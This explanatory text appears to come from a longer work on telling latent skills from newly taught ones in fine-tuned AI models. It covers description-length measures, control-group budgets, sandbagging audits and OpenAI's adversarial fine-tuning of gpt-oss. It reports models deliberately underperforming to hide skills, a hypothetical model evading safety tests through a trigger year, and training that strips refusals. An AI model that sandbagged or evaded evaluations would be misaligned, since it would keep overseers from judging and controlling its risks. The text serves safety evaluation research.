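A loss can be read as the number of bits needed to transmit the correct answer. If a model gives that answer a probability of p, the best code based on the model's predictions takes −log₂ p bits. An answer with a probability of 25% takes 2 bits, and one with a probability of 87% takes about 0.2.

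Suppose Alice has a set of questions with answers, and Bob has only the questions. They start with identical copies of a model and agree on how to train it. Alice sends the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions. Bob decodes it, and both train their copies on it. She then sends the second answer using the updated model, and they repeat this for the remaining answers. At the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any parameters. The length of her whole message is the sum of the model's losses on the answers, each measured just before the model trained on that answer.

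Some of that message did the model no lasting good. Even the finished model can't predict every new answer, and its average loss on fresh examples shows how many bits per answer it still needs. Taking that away for each of the n examples leaves the part the model absorbed:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model trains on it, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on examples it hasn't seen. If training makes several passes through the examples, the sum includes only the first pass, and later passes affect the measure only by changing L_test. An older measure, surplus description length, instead subtracts the lowest loss that any setting of the parameters could reach, which is usually unknown.

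Suppose a model's losses on four training examples are 2.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits, and its final test loss is 0.2. The losses add up to 3.0, and subtracting four times 0.2 gives an EDL of 2.2 bits. A second model trains on a thousand examples, and its loss falls evenly from 2.0 to 0.2, so its losses average 1.1 and add up to 1,100 bits. Subtracting a thousand times 0.2 gives an EDL of 900 bits. Both models started and finished at the same loss, but the second absorbed about 400 times as much information.

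### The expected signs of elicitation and teaching

The total alone doesn't show whether the model was learning something new, so Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. The table shows this for the two invented models, assuming the test loss at each stopping point equals the last training loss.

| Examples used | First model, total EDL | First model, EDL per example | Second model, total EDL | Second model, EDL per example |
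|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 bits | 0.55 | 0.01 bits | 0.003 |
| 100 | 2.2 bits | 0.022 | 9 bits | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 bits | 0.0022 | 900 bits | 0.9 |

The first model shows the pattern they predict for elicitation: a small total, and less from each example as the set grows. A few examples settle what the task is and the rest are redundant. They mention the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all correct replies. A model that can add needs only to learn which kind of reply is wanted, and choosing among three equally likely kinds takes 1.6 bits. (Such a model had misunderstood the request, so a low EDL would not show that it had been unwilling to add.)

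In teaching, EDL per example may rise at first, as it does for the second model. Donoway and colleagues explain this with a task made up of K separate concepts, each of which the model learns the first time it meets an example of it. If the examples come at random and knowing a concept saves Δ bits per example, the expected total is approximately

EDL = KΔ[1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)]

Early in training, the model learns concepts that rarely come up again in the test, so EDL per example starts low. With 100 concepts worth 5 bits each, it is about 0.2 bits after 10 examples, peaks at about 1.5 bits after 179, and falls to 0.5 bits after 1,000. An experimenter who compared only 1,000 examples with 2,000 would see it falling and could easily mistake teaching for elicitation.

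The third predicted sign concerns the small add-ons that many experimenters train instead of the whole network. An add-on starts to do worse than full fine-tuning when it has to absorb too many bits per trained parameter. Donoway and colleagues put this threshold at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and more than 1 for teaching, and say the reason for these values is an open question. The teaching threshold is at least of the same order as Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits.

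If the thresholds are right, the number of parameters separates the two cases less well than the number of bits. The first invented model would need 22 to 220 parameters to absorb its 2.2 bits, and the second would need up to about 900 for its 900 bits. The information differs by a factor of about 400, but the number of parameters differs by a factor of only 4 to 41.

### One decisive example

A small EDL can also come from learning something new. Donoway and colleagues describe a learner that considers a set of rules equally likely and then sees an example that only one of them fits. With 1,024 rules, that example removes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of uncertainty, and the learner then knows which rule applies.

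They say that the example adds only log₂ k bits to EDL, where k is the number of possible answers, so a yes-or-no answer would add 1 bit. But their proof assumes both that exactly one rule fits the example and that equally many rules lead to each possible answer. Both can be true only if k equals m, the number of rules, in which case log₂ k equals log₂ m. If only one of 1,024 rules predicts "yes", a learner that gives every rule equal weight assigns "yes" a probability of 1/1,024, and seeing that answer adds the full 10 bits.

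Even 10 bits is very little, and it would come from one example. Donoway and colleagues use this model to explain elicitation, where the rules are skills the network already has and the example picks one out. The arithmetic is the same if the network could follow the rules but never has. A network that learned the "apples" rule from one example would therefore have a low EDL that soon stopped growing.

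### Learning the format first

Many tasks require both a right answer and a particular way of writing it. Suppose a model guesses on four-option questions, so its loss on each answer is 2 bits. The expected wording, "The answer is", adds 6 bits of loss on the first example and none afterwards. The model never gets better at the questions, but its total loss on n examples is 2n + 6 bits. Subtracting its final test loss of 2 bits per example leaves an EDL of 6 bits. EDL per example falls as the training set grows, as it would if training had brought out a latent skill.

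If the model does eventually learn to answer the questions, EDL per example may fall while it learns the format and then rise. A very brief retraining could end before the rise. Donoway and colleagues recommend either teaching the format beforehand or counting only the loss on the answer itself, which in this example would give an EDL of zero. Learning the format also inflated Oak's gain in the UK audit, where a correct transcript also showed the model how to write its commands.

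A lower loss doesn't guarantee a better score, either. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on just 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, even though their loss on held-out text fell. They probably learned features of the solutions, such as their style, that made the text easier to predict but didn't help them solve problems. As a rough comparison group, these smaller models suggest that 29 solutions are not enough to teach reasoning to just any model, although a larger model may learn more from the same examples.

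EDL can also make an important skill look negligible if few test examples require it. A rule that saves 5 bits on 1% of the inputs lowers the average loss by only 0.05 bits. To measure a rare skill, an experimenter has to use test examples that require it.

### The same model with a different EDL

EDL depends on how the experimenter trains the model as well as on what the model knows. A lower learning rate makes the loss fall more slowly. If the first invented model's loss took 40 examples to fall evenly from 2.0 to 0.2 bits, its EDL would be 36 bits instead of 2.2.

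Training programs also usually process examples in batches and update the parameters once per batch, so every example in the first batch counts at the original loss. With a batch of 32 and a loss of 2.0, the first batch would contribute 32 × (2.0 − 0.2) = 57.6 bits, even if one example would have been enough. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence on the training method a real property of learning, since some methods extract information more efficiently than others. An EDL therefore has no meaning on its own, and comparisons between models or tasks are fair only if the training method stays the same.

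Training for too long can make EDL negative. If a model memorizes its examples and gets worse at predicting new ones, its final test loss can exceed its average loss during training. The theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning. Extending it to reinforcement learning would take further work, so nobody can yet use it to measure how much training on one mathematics problem or with random rewards added to the Qwen models.

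### Teaching multiplication beforehand

Donoway and colleagues' companion paper, *Bits That Count* (2026), tested these ideas on Llama 3 language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a TinyStories model. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach a comparable score. A few bits from a single example were often enough to achieve a large part of a model's best performance. As the training set grew, EDL per fragment of text fell steadily for elicitation but rose at first for teaching.

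In the most useful experiment, the researchers first taught a model multiplication written with operators, then measured how much information it needed for a task it had previously had to learn from scratch. The amount fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from that of teaching to that of elicitation. Since the researchers had supplied the skill, this is good evidence that having it caused both changes.

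As with fast learning, though, needing few bits doesn't show that a model already had the skill, because an unskilled model may need just as few to learn a very simple task.

To check the measure, the researchers shuffled the answers among the training examples, and EDL fell almost to zero. A model can memorize shuffled answers, but doing so doesn't help it answer new questions. A clearly positive EDL therefore means that the model learned a pattern that carried over to new examples, though the pattern could be a shortcut rather than the intended skill.

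### The shortest program that does the task

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of a computer program instead of the progress of a training run. The superficial alignment hypothesis is that language models learn nearly all their knowledge and abilities in their original training, and that later training mostly teaches them how to present what they have learned.

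They define a task by its inputs, the probability of each input and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score is its expected score on a random input. Then, for a chosen target score:

- C(T) is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target on task T.
- C(T | model) is the length of the shortest such program when it can also use the model.
- C(T) − C(T | model) is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

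To reach a target of 90% on arithmetic word problems, a program without a language model would have to interpret ordinary English, plan the steps and do the sums, so C(T) is presumably very large. With access to a good model, a short program that prompts it properly might be enough. Access to a model can never make the shortest program longer, because a program doesn't have to use it.

No general method can compute these lengths, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs of three kinds. The first puts instructions or worked examples in the model's prompt. The second contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them when it runs. The third contains the trained weights of a small add-on. The program's length includes its data, which the researchers compressed using the model itself. A program of the second kind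 is much like Alice's message to Bob, except that it has to include the questions, and its length isn't reduced to account for what the model still can't predict.

Before any adaptation, the three models tested, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. A program of 4,358 bits raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The scripts for the prompting methods take up 3,704 bits, so if this program used one of those methods, its prompt added only about 650 bits. For translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a reference.

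Further improvement required a much longer program. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of 151 kilobytes, the size of an ordinary photograph. That is about 1.2 million bits, 275 times as many as it took to reach 72.2%, and much longer programs hardly raised the score further. Still, the programs that gave strong performance on some tasks were very small compared with the original training data, which runs to tens of terabytes.

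When retraining only the last layer fails to bring out a skill, the model may still have it. An earlier study concluded that reasoning goes beyond what a model already knows, because training the output layer alone was not enough to bring it out. That failure came at least partly from the choice of what to train. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B, the resulting programs were long and the scores low, and other methods did better with fewer bits.

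### Before and after post-training

After a model's original training, called pre-training, developers usually add post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared models before and after each stage. With random parameters, Olmo3-7B never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, whatever program they used. After pre-training, it could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of about 5 million bits, or 600 kilobytes. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made very little difference to the score.

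Post-training also raised the best score the models could reach. For SmolLM3, the smallest of the three, it went from 58.4% to 82.8%. But post-training had included material from the GSM8K training set, which could explain some of the gain and some of the drop in program length. The researchers also ran the comparison on two other tasks to separate this effect.

The program lengths for pre-trained models may be far too high. SmolLM3's score on GSM8K kept rising until the program reached 50 billion bits, or about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the entire model, so the program in effect contained a replacement model. The GSM8K training data is only about 30 million bits. A program that contained the training data and repeated the fine-tuning would be more than a thousand times shorter, if it could reach the same score.

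Whether the pre-trained Olmo3-7B "already had" the skill depends on the score required and the number of bits allowed. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ask whether a 1,000-bit program that reaches 90% would count as superficial, and say there does not seem to be a principled way to decide. They report the whole curve of length against score instead. An experimenter who needs a yes-or-no answer has to set the limit on retraining some other way, such as by comparison with other learners.

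### A simple new rule is cheap too

All three measures can give a low figure for something the model has never done. For example, encoding the invented language's 40 meanings takes about 530 bits, and spelling the words takes another 940 if each has five letters. A program could therefore put the whole dictionary in a model's prompt using about 1,500 bits plus a few lines of code. That is in the same range as the program that got Olmo3-32B to solve 72.2% of the arithmetic problems. The model could not have learned an invented language beforehand, so a low figure is not enough to show a latent skill.

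The two cases differ in C(T), the number of bits needed to do the task without the model. A short script with the same dictionary can translate the invented language word for word, so C(T) is also around 1,500 bits plus some code, and the difference between C(T) and C(T | model) is close to zero. For the arithmetic problems, C(T | model) is at most 4,358 bits and C(T) is almost certainly far larger, so the model must contain most of what the task requires. A low C(T | model) is a sign of existing skill only if C(T) is high. The tic-tac-toe task in the UK audit fails this condition, because a recipe of fewer than ten bits was enough to beat a predictable opponent.

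This is why Vergara-Browne and colleagues restrict their hypothesis to complex tasks, meaning those with a high C(T). EDL and the number of trained parameters do not include this condition, because both measure only what the retraining adds to an existing model.

An untrained network is a poor substitute for C(T) because it would need a great deal of training to learn a task that a short script can do. Comparing against it would bring back the problem with Shah and colleagues' definition of capability.

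An experimenter can often prove that a task is too simple but can hardly ever prove that it is complex enough. One short program that does the task without the model is enough to show that C(T) is low. Failing to find one shows very little, since one may exist that nobody has thought of. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say that C(T) is difficult to estimate for this reason, and they do not report the difference for any of their tasks. Subtracting one upper bound from another would not give a reliable estimate of that difference.

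Even a large difference doesn't prove that the model already had the skill. Suppose the task is to read a sentence in the invented language and write a good English story about it. Without the model, this would take a very long program, because writing a good story requires knowing English well. With the model, it takes little more than the dictionary. The model therefore contains nearly all the information the task requires, but it could not have done the task at all before the retraining, because the 1,500 bits it lacked were essential.

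The experimenter therefore also needs to know what the added bits did. If they only selected which of its abilities the model uses, it should do equally well on tasks that the retraining examples don't cover. If they supplied the dictionary, it should fail when a story needs a word outside the dictionary's forty.

The difference between the two measurements matters to someone deciding whether to release a model, even if its meaning for "skill" remains unclear. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using it to judge how much easier a release would make a dangerous task. If the difference is small, outsiders could do the task almost as easily without the model. If it is large, the release would give them most of what they need, whether or not the model could do the task before retraining.

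## Choosing the budget and the comparisons

An experimenter who wants a yes-or-no answer has to limit the retraining, but no single number of steps or examples suits every agent. The learning rate alone can change the suitable number of steps tenfold. Greenblatt and colleagues used a rate of 0.0000015 on tasks with long answers and a tenth of that on multiple-choice questions. Each step at the lower rate moves the parameters about a tenth as far, so 100 steps on one type of task are not comparable with 100 steps on the other.

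Counting examples is no better, because the number needed depends on the size of the model and, as with the password-locked models, on the length of the answers. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that small models trained on more locking data were harder to unlock. The experimenter can't know how much of that data an agent has seen if someone else trained it.

The number of steps also depends on who does the retraining. *TamperBench* (2026) is a set of tests for how well models keep their safeguards under hostile fine-tuning. It notes that groups proposing a defense often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best defenses hold for only several hundred when other groups attack them. A step count therefore reflects the experimenter's choice of data and settings as well as what the model already knows.

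The limit in the Codex definition doesn't help either. It allows much less data than the original training used, but that can still be enough for an agent to learn a new skill.

### Setting the budget from two groups

The alternative is to find out how fast other agents learn, and to take the budget from them:

1. Choose the score that counts as success, on held-out tasks.
2. Collect agents that have the skill but don't show it, and control learners that lack it. Both should otherwise resemble the agent in question.
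3. Give both groups the same retraining, with the same examples, learning rate and trainable parameters, and record every agent's score at many points along the way.
4. Plot the share of each group that has succeeded against the budget, and find the budget at which the two shares differ most.
5. Fix that budget, then retrain the agent in question and score it at that point only.
6. Repeat the retraining with scrambled labels or with rewards that carry no information.

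Keeping the best of several passes exaggerated the gains in the UK audit, and fixing the budget beforehand prevents this. Picking the budget that gives the largest difference between the groups exaggerates that difference for the same reason, so it's worth checking the chosen budget on a few new agents from each group.

### The coin-seeking agent

Suppose an experimenter has a CoinRun agent that runs past moved coins, and she wants to know whether it could already steer toward one. For the skilled group, she trains 20 agents to steer toward a moved coin when the screen has a blue border and to run to the end wall when it doesn't. She uses the border to check that each agent still has the skill. For the control group, she trains 20 agents on levels without coins and rewards them for reaching the end wall. They jump and dodge as well as the skilled agents but have never been rewarded for approaching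 a coin.

She then retrains all 40 on levels with no border, where only a coin in a random place earns a reward. An agent succeeds if it picks up the coin in at least 80% of 500 new levels, chosen so that an agent running straight to the end would miss it. The results in the table are invented.

| Updates | Skilled agents that succeed (of 20) | Control learners that succeed (of 20) | Difference |
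|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 25 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 50 | 18 | 1 | 17 |
| 100 | 19 | 6 | 13 |
| 400 | 20 | 17 | 3 |

The difference is largest at 50 updates, so she sets the budget there and retrains the original agent. Suppose it succeeds. The likelihood ratio compares how common that result is in the two groups:

(18/20) / (1/20) = 18

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. If she thought there was a 50% chance that the agent had the skill, the odds go from 1:1 to 18:1, a probability of about 95%. If she thought there was a 10% chance, the odds go from 1:9 to 2:1, or 67%. Had the agent failed, the ratio would have been (2/20) / (19/20), or about 0.11, and a 50% probability would have fallen to about 10%.

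With a budget of 400 updates, success would have a likelihood ratio of only 20/17, which would raise the probability that an agent already had the skill from 50% to 54%. With 10 updates, 14 of the 20 skilled agents would still have failed, so failure would be very weak evidence that an agent lacked the skill.

Choosing the budget with the largest difference makes sense if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If missing the skill would be much worse, she might prefer 100 updates, which would miss one skilled agent in 20 instead of two but give a false alarm for six controls.

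### One success in twenty

The ratio of 18 depends on the one control agent that succeeded. If that agent had narrowly failed, the ratio would have been undefined, and if one more had succeeded, it would have been 9.

One success in 20 gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 25% for the false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 25% and the success rate for skilled agents is 90%, the likelihood ratio is only 3.6, and a success raises the probability that an agent has the skill from 50% to 78%. If the false-alarm rate is instead 0.1%, a success raises that probability to above 99%.

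There is also a simple correction. If every possible success rate was equally plausible before the experiment, and s agents out of n succeed, the probability that the next one succeeds is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This correction gives 2/22, or 9%, for the control learners and 19/22, or 86%, for the skilled agents. The likelihood ratio becomes 9.5, and the probability that the agent has the skill falls from 95% to 90%, which is fairer to report. The correction also gives a finite ratio of 14 at 25 updates, where no control learner succeeded.

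Using more control learners would narrow the interval considerably. If 10 of 200 controls succeeded, it would run from about 2% to 9%, and the probability that an agent already had the skill, given that it succeeded, would lie between about 91% and 97%, again taking the 90% as exact. Retraining one control 200 times would not achieve this, because it measures random variation between retraining runs rather than differences between agents.

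Training 200 agents to play CoinRun is expensive, and nobody will train 200 large language models for this purpose. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the full paper on the UK audit, that their ten specially built models, five in a trial game and five in the final one, are too few to estimate how often their methods err. If none of four control learners succeeds, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate still reaches 60%, so the result can support a judgment but not a reliable likelihood ratio.

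### How far to hold out the test

The coin agents face new levels in the final test so that they can't pass by repeating moves from the retraining. But if the test differs too much from the retraining, an agent may go on hiding the skill. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers a developer who wants to know whether a model can evade safety tests by misbehaving only when it sees the year 2024. Training the model directly on that task could teach it the trick, which even GPT-2, a very weak model by later standards, could probably learn. If the developer trains the model on other tasks to avoid this, the model might deliberately underperform only on the evasion task.

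When there are few tasks, splitting them at random can still leave the retraining set without any on which the model underperforms. Redwood Research imagines ten dangerous tasks, five for retraining and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, there is an even chance that this task is in the test half. Something similar happened with Oak, which sandbagged only on tasks with tools.

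The held-out tasks should have new answers but keep whatever might trigger the underperformance. In the coin experiment, for example, the final levels have new layouts but still no blue border. For facts, it is best to retrain on some facts and test on other, independent facts, as Deeb and Roger did.

### Runs with nothing to learn from

A run with scrambled labels shows how much of a gain depends on the examples being correct. The experimenter shuffles the answers among the questions and keeps everything else the same, including the number of steps and the learning rate. Suppose a model scores 30% on multiple-choice questions before retraining, 70% after retraining on correct answers and 45% after retraining on shuffled ones. The model can still learn the answer format from shuffled answers, and any further training may weaken a habit, so up to 15 of the 40 points gained may not depend on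 correct answers.

The other 25 points are harder to interpret. Training on the correct answers may have added knowledge, or it may have led the model to answer accurately using knowledge it already had. Training on the shuffled answers may also have lowered the score, since three in four would be wrong, in which case the correct answers contributed less than 25 points.

Shuffling long answers removes less information than it seems to, because a model could still learn some programming from a working program paired with the wrong problem. A gain after training on shuffled answers is therefore weaker evidence of a latent skill than a gain after training with random rewards, which carry no information about the task.

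The comparison run also has to be the same length as the real one. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on poor answers, and where scores rose, they rose most after four times as many passes as were used with good demonstrations. An experimenter who ran the comparison that long would overestimate how much of the real gain came from further training alone.

The experimenter could give the coin agent rewards at random moments. If it began to go after coins, it very probably already had the skill, because random rewards couldn't have taught it. If nothing changed, she would learn little, because random rewards tend to strengthen what an agent already does, and this one runs to the right. She should try random rewards on the skilled group first. If those agents don't respond either, she can't conclude anything from the coin agent's lack of response.

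### When the only control is a weaker model

For a large language model, the only available control learner may be a smaller model, which will often learn more slowly for reasons unrelated to the skill.

The auditors in the UK game had a similar problem with their reference model. Before they could retrain anything, they compared how much each model improved with various prompts, including ones that shouldn't help, such as Bible verses. Taylor and colleagues report that different benign models responded to different prompts, which made comparison with the reference model "ineffective and misleading". The auditors also expected the other models to be more capable than the reference, so they became suspicious of Yew, which was only a padded copy of the reference.

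One remedy is to compare how fast the two models learn tasks that neither can already know. Suppose the smaller model needs 400 updates to learn one invented language and 600 to learn another, while the larger model needs 100 for each. The larger model then learns four to six times as fast when both start from nothing. If the smaller model takes 1,200 updates to succeed at the task in question, a larger model without the skill should take roughly 200 to 300. The larger model's general speed would therefore explain success after 250 updates, but not after 40.

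The invented tasks have to resemble the real one for the comparison to work. A model that knows a lot of chemistry may learn a new laboratory procedure quickly without ever having known it. Training the model on an invented procedure might reveal that advantage, but training it on an invented language would not.

Models of different sizes from the same family can also serve as a comparison. Redwood Research suggests looking for a model whose performance departs from the trend set by the others, but warns that many abilities don't follow a smooth trend. An early version of the tested model, saved before it was trained on the relevant material, would be a better control if the developer kept one.

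The experimenter also has to be sure that the control lacks the skill, which is harder than showing that another agent has it. The rules of the UK game barred the builders from making a benign model more than five points worse than its original, because nobody could reliably verify that a model had lost an ability. If some of the controls already have the skill, they will learn fast and make the false-alarm rate look too high. The test will then seem less informative than it is, which is the safer mistake when the verdict might be an accusation of sandbagging.

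### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

Evaluators who decide whether to release a model often retrain it for a different purpose. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its parameters and train it further. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes an imagined attacker with good technical knowledge and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. That is much less computing time than the original training took, but retraining on that scale is still far from brief.

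Researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward a model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it on biology, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking exercises.

On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fully retrained version scored above the human experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains in biology partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability, and say elsewhere that most of the improvement came from training against refusals and from the browser. They also report results for a version trained only to stop refusing, which is more useful for testing latent skill because rewarding compliance teaches very little biology.

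In hacking, the original model never refused the test exercises, and retraining made little difference. The score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Most of the observed failures were general, such as using time poorly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

They trained on 264 easier hacking exercises, used a separate set to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level set for the final test. They also blocked web pages that contained solutions.

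OpenAI's researchers retrained gpt-oss but not the other companies' open models they compared it with. In a test for unused skills this would be a serious gap, because nobody could tell whether the gains were specific to gpt-oss. It mattered less here because they wanted to know whether gpt-oss would add to the danger from models already available. Without retraining, the other models looked weaker, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Even so, the researchers found that gpt-oss added little to the danger. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach the "High" risk level in either field.

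Training against refusals would not have been enough if the model had been hiding its ability in some other way. Taylor and colleagues tried this training on both sandbagging models in the UK audit. Refusals almost disappeared, but the hidden skills did not come back, and most scores fell. Redwood Research argues that general training of this kind removes only the underperformance that appears during it. To rule out more selective underperformance, a developer has to train on the dangerous task itself and assume that the model also underperforms on the training examples, that doing so lowers its reward or raises its loss, and that training then removes the behavior.

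Each assumption can fail. Human demonstrations, for example, may use a worse method than the model does. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants did, so training them to work like people could lower their performance.

### What someone could reach at a given cost

Redwood Research distinguishes between limiting what a person could get out of a model by modifying it and limiting what the model might do by itself once it is in use. Whether retraining brought out a latent skill or taught a new one matters for what the model might do by itself, because an unmodified model can't use a skill that only the retraining gave it. It may not matter when the concern is a person modifying the model, since someone who can make a model dangerous for $10,000 is equally dangerous either way.

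The two purposes therefore call for different tests:

| | Did the agent already have the skill? | What could an adversary reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Where skilled and unskilled agents differ most | Whatever the adversary could afford |
| Skill learned during retraining | Causes a false alarm | Counts toward the result |
| Main comparison | Control learners without the skill | What the adversary could do without this model |
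| Useful result | A probability | A curve of performance against cost |

A latent skill still matters indirectly to the risk assessor, because bringing it out is usually cheaper than teaching a new skill. Greenblatt and colleagues' fine-tuning runs on models with about seven billion parameters took around an hour on a single H100, a processor for AI work, and their reinforcement learning runs took three. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, a fine-tuning run costs about $3 and a reinforcement learning run about $9. But an attacker would also have to find settings that work, and the researchers made about 4,000 runs in all.

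Computation is a better unit for the budget than the number of attempts. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a study of attacks on models' safeguards, adds up the arithmetic operations an attacker needs and plots the risk against the total. Within a single model, some kinds of harm took up to about five times as much computation to elicit as others. Attacks that needed a lot of computation needed much more against larger models, but larger size gave very little protection against low-computation attacks based on ready-made prompts. Averaging over all attacks would hide both results.

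The number of attempts the model needs after retraining also matters. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional hacking set at least once. An attacker searching published code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but one trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably couldn't.

Recent work on open models puts more weight on the adversary's budget than on the typical user's. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that the largest models still take substantial computing power and expertise to retrain. But one successful attacker can share the retrained model with people who have neither. The framework therefore calls for developers of open models to act on lower test scores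 than developers who keep control of their models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider tests of modified versions necessary for estimating the real risk. They argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defense can only make them harder to remove.

A test before release also has to allow for future attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber and outperform any lone terrorists they stood in for. But no team can stand in for everyone who will later work on an open model, using methods not yet invented. A company that keeps its model's parameters secure can repeat the test as methods improve and restrict the model if the result changes. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o in 2025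 but could not do the same with copies of gpt-oss. The budget for testing an open model therefore has to include a margin for more efficient retraining in the future, even though a test with a budget that large can't show whether the model already had the skill.
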